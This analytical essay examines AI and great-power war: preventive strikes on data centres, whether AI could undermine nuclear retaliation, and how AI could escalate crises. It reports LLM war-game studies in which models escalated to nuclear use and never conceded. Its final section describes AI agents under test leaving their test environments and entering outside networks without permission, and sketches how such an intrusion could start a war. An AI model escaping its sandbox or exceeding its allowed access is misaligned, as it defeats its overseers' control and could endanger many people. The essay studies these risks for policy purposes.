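The Chinese case is fairly strong evidence against an attack over AI, because the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons at the time and China had none, whereas both countries have them today. The military attacks that did serious damage to nuclear programmes, including those on Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025, hit states without nuclear weapons. Iraq did fire missiles at Israel's Dimona nuclear site in 1991, when Israel already had nuclear weapons, but they missed the reactor. The Chinese case would be less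 reassuring if leaders came to believe the strongest claims about superintelligence, which imply that a rival's system might disarm them. China's first few bombs could not have done that to the United States.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

Data centres have already become military targets. On 1 March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones damaged three Gulf sites belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The company confirmed direct hits on two sites in the United Arab Emirates and damage from a nearby drone at a third, in Bahrain, in a statement included in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The Uptime Institute, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the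 largest cloud providers.

The strikes were aimed at wartime infrastructure, not AI progress. According to *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026), Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it ran work for the US military. This may be partly wartime propaganda, but the Guards did not mention slowing down American AI. The outages affected banking, payments and similar services, and companies developing the most advanced models could continue their work elsewhere.

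*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but the military did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations. As armed forces use AI more, its data centres will become targets for the same reason as airfields and fuel depots. A government could bomb them during a war over Taiwan, for example, even if it was not trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence.

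The strikes showed that fairly cheap drones can put large, expensive buildings out of action, and services were still disrupted ten days later. That is a serious problem for a bank, but similar damage would not delay an AI developer with several other sites for nearly as long as a preventive attack would need to. Iran was also already at war, so the strikes provide little evidence that a government at peace would do the same.

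### The report on striking Chinese data centres

In September 2026, several news outlets reported that Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, wanted the United States to prepare for strikes on Chinese data centres. The stories were about *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Stokes's report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published on 27 August. The report considers how AGI would affect competition between the two countries, without judging whether or when AGI will arrive. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* nevertheless said the report suggests AGI is inevitable.

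The quotations in TechRadar's article are also milder than its headline. Stokes lists ways to interfere with "the leading state's AGI systems", starting with infiltration and cyberattacks, which he thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He puts missiles and bombs last and calls them the most dangerous option. At an online event about the report, he reportedly said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He therefore wants the government to prepare for the option, which is a significant step, but he is not recommending an attack.

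China's state-run press paid little attention to the difference. Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers?* called such talk "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that CNAS's ideas could become policy because of its close ties to the government. Global Times is a nationalist newspaper with its own reasons to sound outraged, so the article doesn't show what China's leaders believe. But Mueller's point about belief applies to threats as well as to AI. If Chinese officials come to expect a strike on their data centres, they have a reason to hide the centres or prepare to strike first, even if nobody in Washington has approved a plan.

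### How likely a preventive attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, developed a framework of variables that shape the pressure for preventive war and applied it to AGI in three scenarios. They assumed rapid technical progress and examined its political consequences. They concluded that war is unlikely, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same ranking for preventive attacks, a wider category that includes attacks that don't lead to war.

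A state that already has AGI may be more likely to attack than one that is losing the race, even though the losing state appears to have more to fear. A government that has AGI knows what the technology will do, while one without it has to guess. The government with AGI might also have better tools for finding and sabotaging a rival's project, and might expect less effective retaliation. If so, the danger would continue after a state won the race, and the most likely attacker could be the winner, which at present would probably be the United States.

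On the other hand, a monopoly on AGI might be too short-lived to defend. If several companies and countries were only months behind, the leader would have to attack all of them, including allies, and keep attacking as they rebuilt. An AGI owner confident in its lead might also see no need to attack anyone.

Burdette and Demelash's conclusion is a judgement without a yearly probability, and other researchers strongly disagree. Hendrycks, for example, thinks preventive action is likely, while Burdette is more sceptical than most. The disagreement narrows if we consider bombing and sabotage separately. The history of nuclear programmes and the difficulty of destroying an AI industry both support Burdette's scepticism about war between major powers. They give much less reason to doubt that states would use cyberattacks or insiders to slow each other's progress.

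### Making an attack less tempting

Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack. A state can protect its AI so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to punish the attacker, or reassure its rival that peace will be tolerable. He includes reassurance because leaders compare war with what they expect from peace. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 despite poor chances of winning a long war, because its leaders thought the alternative was hopeless. Threats alone may do little to deter a government in that position.

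Each approach has drawbacks. Protection is expensive and may slow down the AI it protects, and a rival can look for whatever remains exposed. Threats of punishment work badly against attacks that nobody can trace. A country that is visibly racing to win will find it difficult to reassure its rival, which will pay more attention to the racing than to the promises.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States concentrate on surviving the transition to AGI, whoever develops it first. Under Rideout, the country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an opponent's new AI-enabled weapons. It would not need to win the race to AGI or slow it down. They take their inspiration from the Cold War, when the superpowers made their nuclear rivalry more stable without ending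 it.

In Powell's model, Rideout works by making the shift in power smaller. If a rival's AGI could not disarm the United States, Americans would have less reason to attack before the rival built it. The strategy would also help if AGI were much less powerful than its enthusiasts expect, since a resilient power supply or a secure military network is useful in any case.

MAIM keeps the peace by leaving every country's AI open to sabotage, while Rideout, Frelinger and Mueller's approach, would make American AI harder to sabotage. If China were relying on being able to sabotage American AI to keep itself safe, stronger American defences could frighten it, even if the United States had no plan to attack. Rideout is still the safer choice if sabotage could not stop a determined state, but the United States would then have to convince China that the protected AI was not a threat.

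## Whether AI could undermine nuclear retaliation

A state about to lose its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, would have to attack first or later give in to its rival on almost everything. States that keep this capability don't face that choice, because a rival that would lose several cities in return has little to gain from attacking, however far ahead it is in other ways.

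North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of America's population, but James Fearon, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, considers it quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can bid higher, even if it is losing on the battlefield.

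Retaliation depends on several kinds of weapons and on the systems that control them:

| Part | What protects it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Water hides them for months at a time | An enemy that finds one can sink it |
| Mobile launchers | They keep moving and hiding | Satellites and aircraft may see them |
| Silos | Thick concrete, and often large numbers | The enemy knows where they are |
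| Aircraft | They can take off and disperse | They are easy to destroy on the ground |
| Warning and command | Duplicate systems, deep bunkers and airborne command posts | Leaders may have only minutes to learn of an attack and send an order |

The United States can launch nuclear weapons from submarines, silos and aircraft. Russia and China also have mobile launchers, while the United Kingdom has only submarines. In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, the former White House official Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment describe three ways to prevent retaliation: destroy the weapons, stop the order to launch, or shoot down the missiles. AI could help with all three, but it would add least against silos, because their locations are already known.

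### Finding mobile launchers

Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry nuclear missiles. Intelligence agencies collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can examine, and AI can search this material for launchers much faster. China shows its launchers at parades, which provides pictures for training the AI.

AI would help an attacker mainly by saving time. A launcher that drives at 60 km/h could be anywhere within 30 km half an hour after a satellite photographs it, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If AI cuts that half hour to five minutes, the area shrinks to about 80 square kilometres, and an attacker would need about a thirty-sixth as many warheads to bombard all of it.

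The defender can make launchers harder to find by moving them faster, since doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area it could be in. It can also hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks and, in a crisis, attack the satellites. Winter-Levy calls the image analysis used to find launchers a proven use of AI, but recognising a truck in a photograph is much easier than following every launcher in a large country while the crews try to hide. How close any government has come to doing that is secret.

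### Tracking submarines

Radar barely penetrates seawater, so submarine hunters rely mainly on sound. Missile submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with other submarines. AI could combine faint sounds with readings from magnetic sensors and with satellite radar images, which might show a submarine's wake.

The best recent evidence suggests that AI would only slightly improve the detection of missile submarines. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, improves detection, and that the gains are gradual. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming water is shrinking the range of underwater detection in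 most of the areas it studied.

Asia Times reports that Chinese articles have described a detection system that would cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5%. Two researchers at the Royal United Services Institute doubt that China has built and tested the dense network of sensors such a system would need. A network in the South China Sea would also do little against American missile submarines, which can patrol in the open ocean.

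Cote (2019) argues that how easily submarines can be found depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where. During parts of the Cold War, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines fairly well because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Russia and China can now keep their submarines close to home and use new sensors to guard them. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, notes that the same technologies can protect submarines as well as threaten them.

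### Breaking into command networks

The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. AI can't do much about a bunker 700 metres underground, but it might find weaknesses in software. Models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos have found many such weaknesses in ordinary programs. It is not publicly known whether they could do the same in secret military networks. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) argues that the United States needs better governance and resilience, as well as new equipment, as it modernises this system.

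An attacker would have to break into the network, stay hidden, possibly for years, and then disable it at exactly the right moment. It couldn't test its software on the real target, because the other side might discover the test and take it for the start of a war. Even disabling the network might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible after its leaders were dead. A cyberattack is therefore more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it, though even a short delay could help an attacker who was ready to destroy the weapons.

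### Shooting down the missiles

A missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly from Russia or China to the United States. In that time, a defence has to detect it, predict its path, distinguish the warhead from decoys and hit it. AI could speed up the predictions and perhaps recognise decoys. But it would need realistic data about them, and a rival can hide that data or use misleading decoys in its missile tests. Decoys are also much cheaper than interceptors.

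Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence programme, is meant to include interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles while their engines were still burning, before they could release decoys. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) models how many satellites this would take. The number depends heavily on how long the missile's engines burn, because a shorter burn means an interceptor has to start closer. The satellites also fall out of orbit and need replacing. AI might make each satellite cheaper, but it can't lengthen the burn of an enemy's missile. Winter-Levy cites a cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a defence that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

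### What a disarming strike would have to achieve

A disarming strike has to work against almost every weapon at once. The table covers a hypothetical state with 100 launchers, where an attacker has the same chance of destroying each one, independently of the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that five or fewer survive |
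|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 6% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 62% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | almost 100% |

Even an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each launcher would probably face some retaliation. Destroying a launcher requires both finding and hitting it, so an attacker that finds 97% of launchers and hits 98% of those it finds destroys only about 95% of them.

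People disagree about whether the last column matters. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think a strike that destroyed 90% of an arsenal would still be pointless, because the remaining 10% could devastate the attacker. The US government has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. But "five launchers" could mean anywhere from five warheads to a thousand, since one submarine can carry as many as 200.

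Missile defence is much more useful after a first strike than against a full attack. If a state launched 100 missiles, a defence that stops 80% of them would let about 20 through. But if the attacker had first struck the state's 100 launchers, destroying each with 95% probability, and each surviving launcher fired one missile, the same defence would raise the attacker's chance of escaping all retaliation from 0.6% to 37%. A state can therefore have good reason to worry about a missile defence that could never stop its whole arsenal.

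Real failures are often correlated, which can help the attacker. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the attacker's AI works properly and the strike destroys each of 100 launchers with 99.9% probability. In the other 10% of cases, decoys fool the AI and the strike destroys only half of them. On average, a launcher still has about a 95% chance of being destroyed, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.6% with independent failures to 81%, because the failures are concentrated in fewer attacks. If decoys do fool the AI, though, about 50 launchers survive.

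Correlated misses can also help the defender. If one warhead destroys a launcher 95% of the time, two independent warheads destroy it 99.75% of the time, and the chance that none of the 100 launchers survives rises from 0.6% to 78%. But if the first warhead misses because the AI gave the wrong location, a second one aimed at the same place will miss too, and the chance stays at 0.6%.

### Why Fearon thinks mutual vulnerability will last

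Fearon argues that AI will not give any state a reliable disarming strike, mainly because nobody can rehearse one. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work together on the first attempt, against an enemy trying to stop them. AI could run simulations, but they would depend on guesses about what the enemy had hidden. If the AI estimated a 99% chance of success and the true figure was 80%, a leader would have no way to find that out before attacking.

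The defender can also make the task harder, often without advanced AI of its own:

- **Decoys** increase the number of targets and make every detection less certain.
- **Randomised movement** leaves nothing to predict. If a commander chooses a route by tossing a coin in private, no amount of intelligence will reveal it in advance.
- **Isolated networks**, with no connection to outside computers, are harder to hack. Commanders can also use random codes printed on paper.
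- **Other delivery routes** avoid missile defences. A state could use underwater drones or smuggle small bombs into the enemy's country.

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, agrees, because nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop. His claim that there is no reliable way into an isolated network is probably too confident. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, damaged machinery at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control systems had no internet connection. But Stuxnet worked slowly on a target that did not suspect it, whereas an attack on nuclear command would have to succeed within minutes. The testing problem is the strongest part of the case, since it remains even if some of the countermeasures fail.

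### Whether faster research could defeat the countermeasures

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that cost has been the main protection for nuclear forces. A defender that needs a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile will lose the competition, but it will win if AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s.

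The leading state could then build radar satellites, underwater drones and tens of thousands of orbiting interceptors at the same time. The satellites would look for submarines and mobile launchers, so one project could expose two kinds of weapons that now protect each other. Pimpale also expects more accurate, less powerful warheads to cut the death toll of a strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders more willing to order one.

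His evidence supports a smaller fall in costs. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and development accounts for 28–48% of spending and administration for another 21–22%. If AI made both free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. To become ten times cheaper, the companies would also have to cut their remaining costs, which include materials and launches, by a factor of three to five. Cheaper components could provide some of that. He also assumes that the rival's costs don't fall, which would require a much longer lead than today's few months. And Sanchez, who did consider satellites, does not think they will expose submarines.

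The two sides differ mainly over whether a threatened state would have time to respond. Fearon assumes that it would, as states usually have since the 1940s. Pimpale imagines a leader that moves so fast that its rival can't afford to keep up. An intelligence explosion would make Pimpale's premise more plausible, though the leader would still have to build and launch its satellites, and other states would see them. Rivals would get no such warning of better software for analysing existing images. A sudden breakthrough is therefore more likely to threaten mobile launchers than submarines, which is bad for Russia and China but would not disarm either.

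*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes the middle position that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk. This seems about right for the longer term. For the years before 2030, Fearon's case is much stronger, and even Pimpale's forecast is for the following decade.

### How fear could make nuclear forces more dangerous

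A government may act on a threat to its weapons before it knows the threat is real. John Shanahan, a retired US general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to locate submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. The state might then take steps that make retaliation more certain but accidental war more likely.

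The simplest response is to build more weapons. If an attacker can destroy each launcher with 99% probability, doubling the number of launchers from 100 to 200 reduces the chance that none survives from 37% to 13%. But the rival now faces twice as many missiles, can't be sure they are only for retaliation, and may build more of its own.

Launch on warning means firing when sensors report an attack, before the enemy's missiles land. It keeps missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but a false alarm could start a nuclear war. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. Missiles from a nearby submarine may leave even less time to think, since Pimpale estimates that a submarine-launched missile on a low path could travel 2,000 km in ten minutes.

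A government that fears losing contact with its forces might also let lower-level commanders decide when to launch. An enemy could no longer prevent retaliation by killing the leaders or cutting their communications. But more people could then start a nuclear war by mistake or without permission, and the government would find it harder to call off an attack. Quieter submarines, more decoys and backup radio links are safer because they protect the weapons without forcing anyone to decide sooner.

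### Whether governments are already responding to AI

Some of these changes are happening, but the publicly known reasons mostly have little to do with AI. The US Defense Department estimated in 2024 that China had more than 600 nuclear warheads and would have over 1,000 by 2030. Researchers found large new fields of Chinese missile silos in satellite images in 2021, before the current AI boom, so fear of today's AI can't explain why China started building them. Analysts more often attribute the buildup to American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* describes China's growing arsenal and the rapid spread of military AI as simultaneous sources of instability, but doesn't claim that one caused the other.

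Launch on warning is also much older than modern AI. The United States and Russia have kept the option since the Cold War, and the Defense Department believes China is developing a similar one. Fear of a sudden nuclear attack led to the British letters and the Soviet Perimeter system, the best-known arrangements for retaliating without orders from living leaders. But governments keep most of their nuclear planning secret, so AI may already influence some decisions that they explain in other ways.

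Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean, is probably the best guide to how a government might react to AI. Fearon links it to Russian worries about American missile defence and to the US withdrawal from a treaty limiting such defences. The United States has only 44 land-based long-range interceptors, far too few to stop a large Russian attack, but Russia developed the new weapon, apparently because it feared the defences might become more capable. A government could react the same way to AI that cannot yet find its submarines.

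## How AI could turn a crisis into a war

Two governments can end up at war even if neither planned to attack. In a crisis, each puts its forces on alert in case the other attacks, and either may take the other's alert as a sign that an attack is coming. The crisis can therefore escalate even when both governments want it to stop. AI could contribute by leaving leaders less time to decide, giving them poor advice that they trust too much, or causing an incident that a rival mistakes for a deliberate attack.

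### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Tensions were already high after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing all 269 people on board. Stanislav Petrov, at the warning centre near Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he recognised it as a false alarm.

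The computer gave the alarm its highest reliability rating, but Petrov reported a malfunction. He later said that he didn't expect anyone to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he distrusted the system because it was new. Ground radar, which was independent of the satellites, then showed no missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the system misidentified as the flames of missile engines. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, so a Soviet launch would also have required his superiors and the country's leaders to believe the alarm.

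Simple arithmetic supports his caution. Suppose that during a crisis there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a real attack on any given day, and that a warning system detects every attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Only about 9% of its alarms would be real. If a second, independent system with the same error rates also gave an alarm that day, the probability of a real attack would rise to about 99%.

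AI might have done better than the Soviet computer, for example by using the angle of the sun to recognise a reflection. But if it had merged the satellite and radar data into a single verdict, officers might not have seen that the two conflicted.

### Less time to decide

A false alarm leads to a launch only if officers pass it on and the leader believes it and gives the order before better information arrives. The table uses invented timings for a leader who wants to be able to launch before the first missile lands.

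| Step | 25 minutes' warning | 15 minutes' warning | 15 minutes' warning, with AI checking the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers check the alarm | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| They reach and brief the leader | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The order reaches the weapons | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Minutes left for the leader to decide | 12 | 2 | 6 |

Faster weapons leave a leader less time to decide, but faster analysis can restore some of that time. The benefit disappears if the government uses the saved minutes to launch sooner rather than to think for longer.

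*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that AI is already shortening the time leaders have to decide. They have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to check a nuclear warning and respond. Hypersonic gliders, which use AI-enabled guidance to steer around radar and defences, could cut this to less than ten minutes.

That is probably too pessimistic for a country with good early-warning satellites, which can detect the heat of the rocket that launches a glider. The country would know that something was coming, though not exactly where it would land. The problem also predates today's AI boom, since Russia declared its first glider operational in 2019. But gliders fly low enough to delay detection by ground radar, the check that proved Petrov right, so an empty radar screen would be weaker evidence of a false alarm.

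AI also speeds up fighting with conventional weapons. During the 2026 war with Iran, American drones searched for hidden missiles while Iranian crews tried to fire them before the drones found them. AI Frontiers cites a military analysis that called this cycle a "90-second war". A similar campaign against China would be much more dangerous because China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. American forces hunting for conventional missiles could destroy nuclear ones by mistake. If China lost dozens of launchers within hours, its leaders might conclude that the United States was trying to disarm them.

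Leaders also make worse decisions when they are rushed, because they tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first few days and later dropped them. The recorded meetings of Kennedy's advisers lasted 43 hours in total, which would be impossible if a government had only six minutes to decide.

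People can still stop this escalation at several points. Officers can refuse to report an attack until two independent sources agree, and commanders can avoid targets that might be nuclear. Most important, a government can make sure before a crisis that its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike. Its leader then doesn't have to launch before the missiles land and can wait to see whether the alarm was false.

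### Poor advice and too much trust in it

Armed forces already use AI to help decide what to attack. According to AI Frontiers, American and Israeli forces used it in the Iran war to track hundreds of thousands of moving objects and pick out possible targets. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, an average of about one every four minutes. Many teams work at once, so we can't infer from this rate how long anyone spent on each target. But people cannot check that many targets without relying heavily on software results and other people's earlier conclusions.

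China's armed forces have similar aims and are building a network that uses AI to combine information from many units and speed up attacks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told the American government broadcaster VOA that China wants to gain an advantage by acting faster than its adversaries. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions people must make.

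There is much less evidence that anyone is using AI to make nuclear decisions. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is only moderately reassuring, because the most secret projects might not appear among those requests.

Bad advice from an AI system could cause a war through several small mistakes. Suppose the system reports an 80% chance that a rival's military exercise is cover for an attack. An analyst puts the conclusion in a briefing but leaves out the uncertainty. The leader puts more forces on alert, and the rival does the same. The AI treats this response as further evidence of an attack and raises its estimate to 95%, although its only new evidence is the rival's reaction to the alert.

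Someone could stop this sequence by looking at the original images, asking a second team to assess them without seeing the AI's answer, or asking the rival what it was doing. These checks work only if people are willing to disagree with the system. Petrov found that easier because his system was new. An officer might hesitate much longer to overrule an AI that had been right for years and could explain its conclusions convincingly.

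AI Frontiers argues that leaders are unlikely ever to depend on AI in this way, because they trust their own judgement and would not hand over the most important decision of their lives or blindly follow a machine's advice. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order the use of nuclear weapons, and he is unlikely to want to share that power.

This is a strong argument against fears of an AI that launches missiles by itself, but a weaker one against fears of bad advice, because a leader who never uses a chatbot may still read briefings by people who do. Leaders depend on others to choose which reports and options they see. If AI shapes those choices, it can influence a leader's decision even if no one has delegated that decision to it.

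### Rivera and colleagues' early simulations

Researchers can test what language models would recommend in a crisis by having them play the leaders in a simulated one. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study of this kind. In each simulation, one model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. The countries could choose from 27 actions, from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times.

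All five models escalated at first, even when the simulation began with no conflict, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 turns. GPT-3.5 escalated most. Its average score on the researchers' severity scale rose from about 10 to 26 in the peaceful scenario. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.1–0.2% of the actions taken by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched any.

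The fifth model was a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes models safer and better at following instructions. About 7% of its actions were nuclear strikes. It once justified using nuclear weapons by writing, "We have it! Let's use it." Nobody would deploy this version as an adviser, but Rivera and colleagues warn that people can remove some of a model's safety training quite easily.

These models are now obsolete, and the researchers called their study a proof of concept. But it showed that models from the same period could behave very differently, and it gave armed forces a reason to test a model's advice before relying on it.

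### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested more capable models at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games with 329 turns in total. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

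The percentages in the first three rows of the table count each side of a game separately, and the last two rows leave out games that a model played against itself.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of threatening an all-out nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
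| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes mostly against military forces. This is a share of games, not of decisions, although AI Frontiers describes it as models reaching for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time. The figure may also overstate how often a model launched a strike, because Payne counted every action above a certain point on his scale, including the threat of an all-out attack, which ranks above a limited strike.

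All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident. Both times, GPT-5.2 had chosen an action near the top of the scale.

GPT-5.2 seemed to escalate much further when it faced a deadline. Its typical peak rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, on a scale where all-out war is 1,000. It lost every game against another model without a deadline, but won most of its games with one. In one game, it behaved cautiously for 18 turns, then on the 19th chose a large nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets. An accident turned the campaign into all-out war.

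The effect is striking, but there were only a few games of each type. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, such as the possible fall of a government, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

Opponents reduced their level of force after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing badly. The mildest choice any model made was to return to the starting position, which the models did in 6.9% of their decisions.

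The rules probably explain part of this. In each turn, the side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Conceding therefore usually moved a side closer to defeat. Real leaders can sometimes gain by compromising, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did over Cuba, when each agreed to withdraw missiles. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) also tests models on arms control, where agreement may be the best result.

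### How human players compare

Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs crisis war games at Stanford University and worked on the study by Rivera and colleagues, has tested people in similar situations. The study cites her earlier games as evidence that human players tend to be more cautious and more willing to de-escalate. In one series with 580 players, Schneider and colleagues examined how cyber weapons affect a nuclear crisis. Players who learned that their own nuclear command system might be vulnerable did not rush to use their weapons. Players who could disable the enemy's system were more dangerous because their confidence in the cyber weapon encouraged them to attack the enemy's nuclear forces.

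This suggests that an AI adviser could do more harm by making leaders overconfident than by frightening them. Some players also responded to their own vulnerability by letting subordinates or machines decide when to launch.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth, Schneider and colleagues, compared how national security experts and language models simulating players responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The people and the models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. How aggressive the models were depended partly on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion or only state the team's decisions. The simulated discussions contained little real interaction between players. The models also failed to reflect the players' backgrounds and preferences, so a simulated general and a simulated diplomat might not disagree as real ones would.

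### What the simulations say about AI's advice

A model's choices in a game do not show what a government would do. No government plans to let a language model command its armed forces, and a model playing a leader has no family or country to lose. It produces decisions that fit the instructions and the story. Payne told his models that one leader was cautious and worried about looking weak, while the other was unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. In some scenarios, he also told them that an opportunity might never return. These details make escalation more likely, but they can't explain all of it, since the three models behaved differently in the same roles.

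For the same reason, we can't conclude that newer models are more warlike. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons in Rivera and colleagues' 2024 simulations, while their successors often did in Payne's. But the eight countries in the 2024 simulations mostly began at peace, whereas Payne's simulations started with a nuclear crisis and rewarded escalation.

The games are more informative about the advice an official might get. An official who asked one of these models for options might get a sensible-looking list with no concessions on it. The omission would be easy to miss, because people notice a bad suggestion more readily than a missing good one. Officials could reduce the problem by asking specifically for the best compromise, or by using the model only to find information. Rivera and colleagues also suspect that different prompts or further training could make the models less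 likely to escalate.

A second weakness was that the models often predicted each other well in long games but failed just before a deadline, when opponents changed their behaviour. In one game, Claude was close to winning and concluded that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening because it had not carried out an earlier threat. GPT-5.2 then threatened an all-out nuclear attack and won. In another, Gemini identified the risk that its opponent's empty threats were hiding a real attack but still predicted restraint. A leader could come to trust such an adviser after weeks of accurate predictions, then be misled by it at a critical moment.

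Armed forces should test AI advice under realistic deadlines, since a model that is cautious without time pressure may not stay cautious under it. Companies have since replaced the models Payne tested, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The weaknesses are still worth looking for, particularly because they would be hard to notice during a real crisis.

### When an AI incident looks like an attack

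During 2026, AI agents under test entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission. Suppose a similar agent from an American company got into a Chinese military network during a confrontation over Taiwan. The incident could escalate in five steps:

1. The agent leaves its test environment and enters the network.
2. Chinese defenders discover it and trace it to the United States.
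3. China's leaders decide that it is preparing the way for an attack.
4. They put forces on alert or disable an American network in return.
5. American leaders, who may not know about the agent, see an unprovoked attack and respond.

The third step is the hardest to get right because investigators can't tell from an intrusion what it was for. The same access can be used for spying, sabotage or nothing at all. The company's records might show what the agent was told to do, but Chinese investigators wouldn't have those records. The US government could say the intrusion was an accident, but it would say the same about a deliberate one.

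In 1983, Petrov's superiors could expect to learn that an alarm was false when no missiles arrived. Here the intrusion would be real, and the only dispute would be about what it meant. But leaders would usually have hours or days to investigate, unless the agent had entered a network that controlled nuclear weapons.

The United States could make its explanation more believable by warning China before China discovered the agent, helping to remove it and handing over some of the records. But the company might not notice in time, and the records could reveal commercial or military secrets. A government might even prefer to leave its rival worried. In Payne's games, only the side that suffered an accident knew that it was one. Models sometimes planned to use their new reputation for recklessness instead of correcting the misunderstanding.

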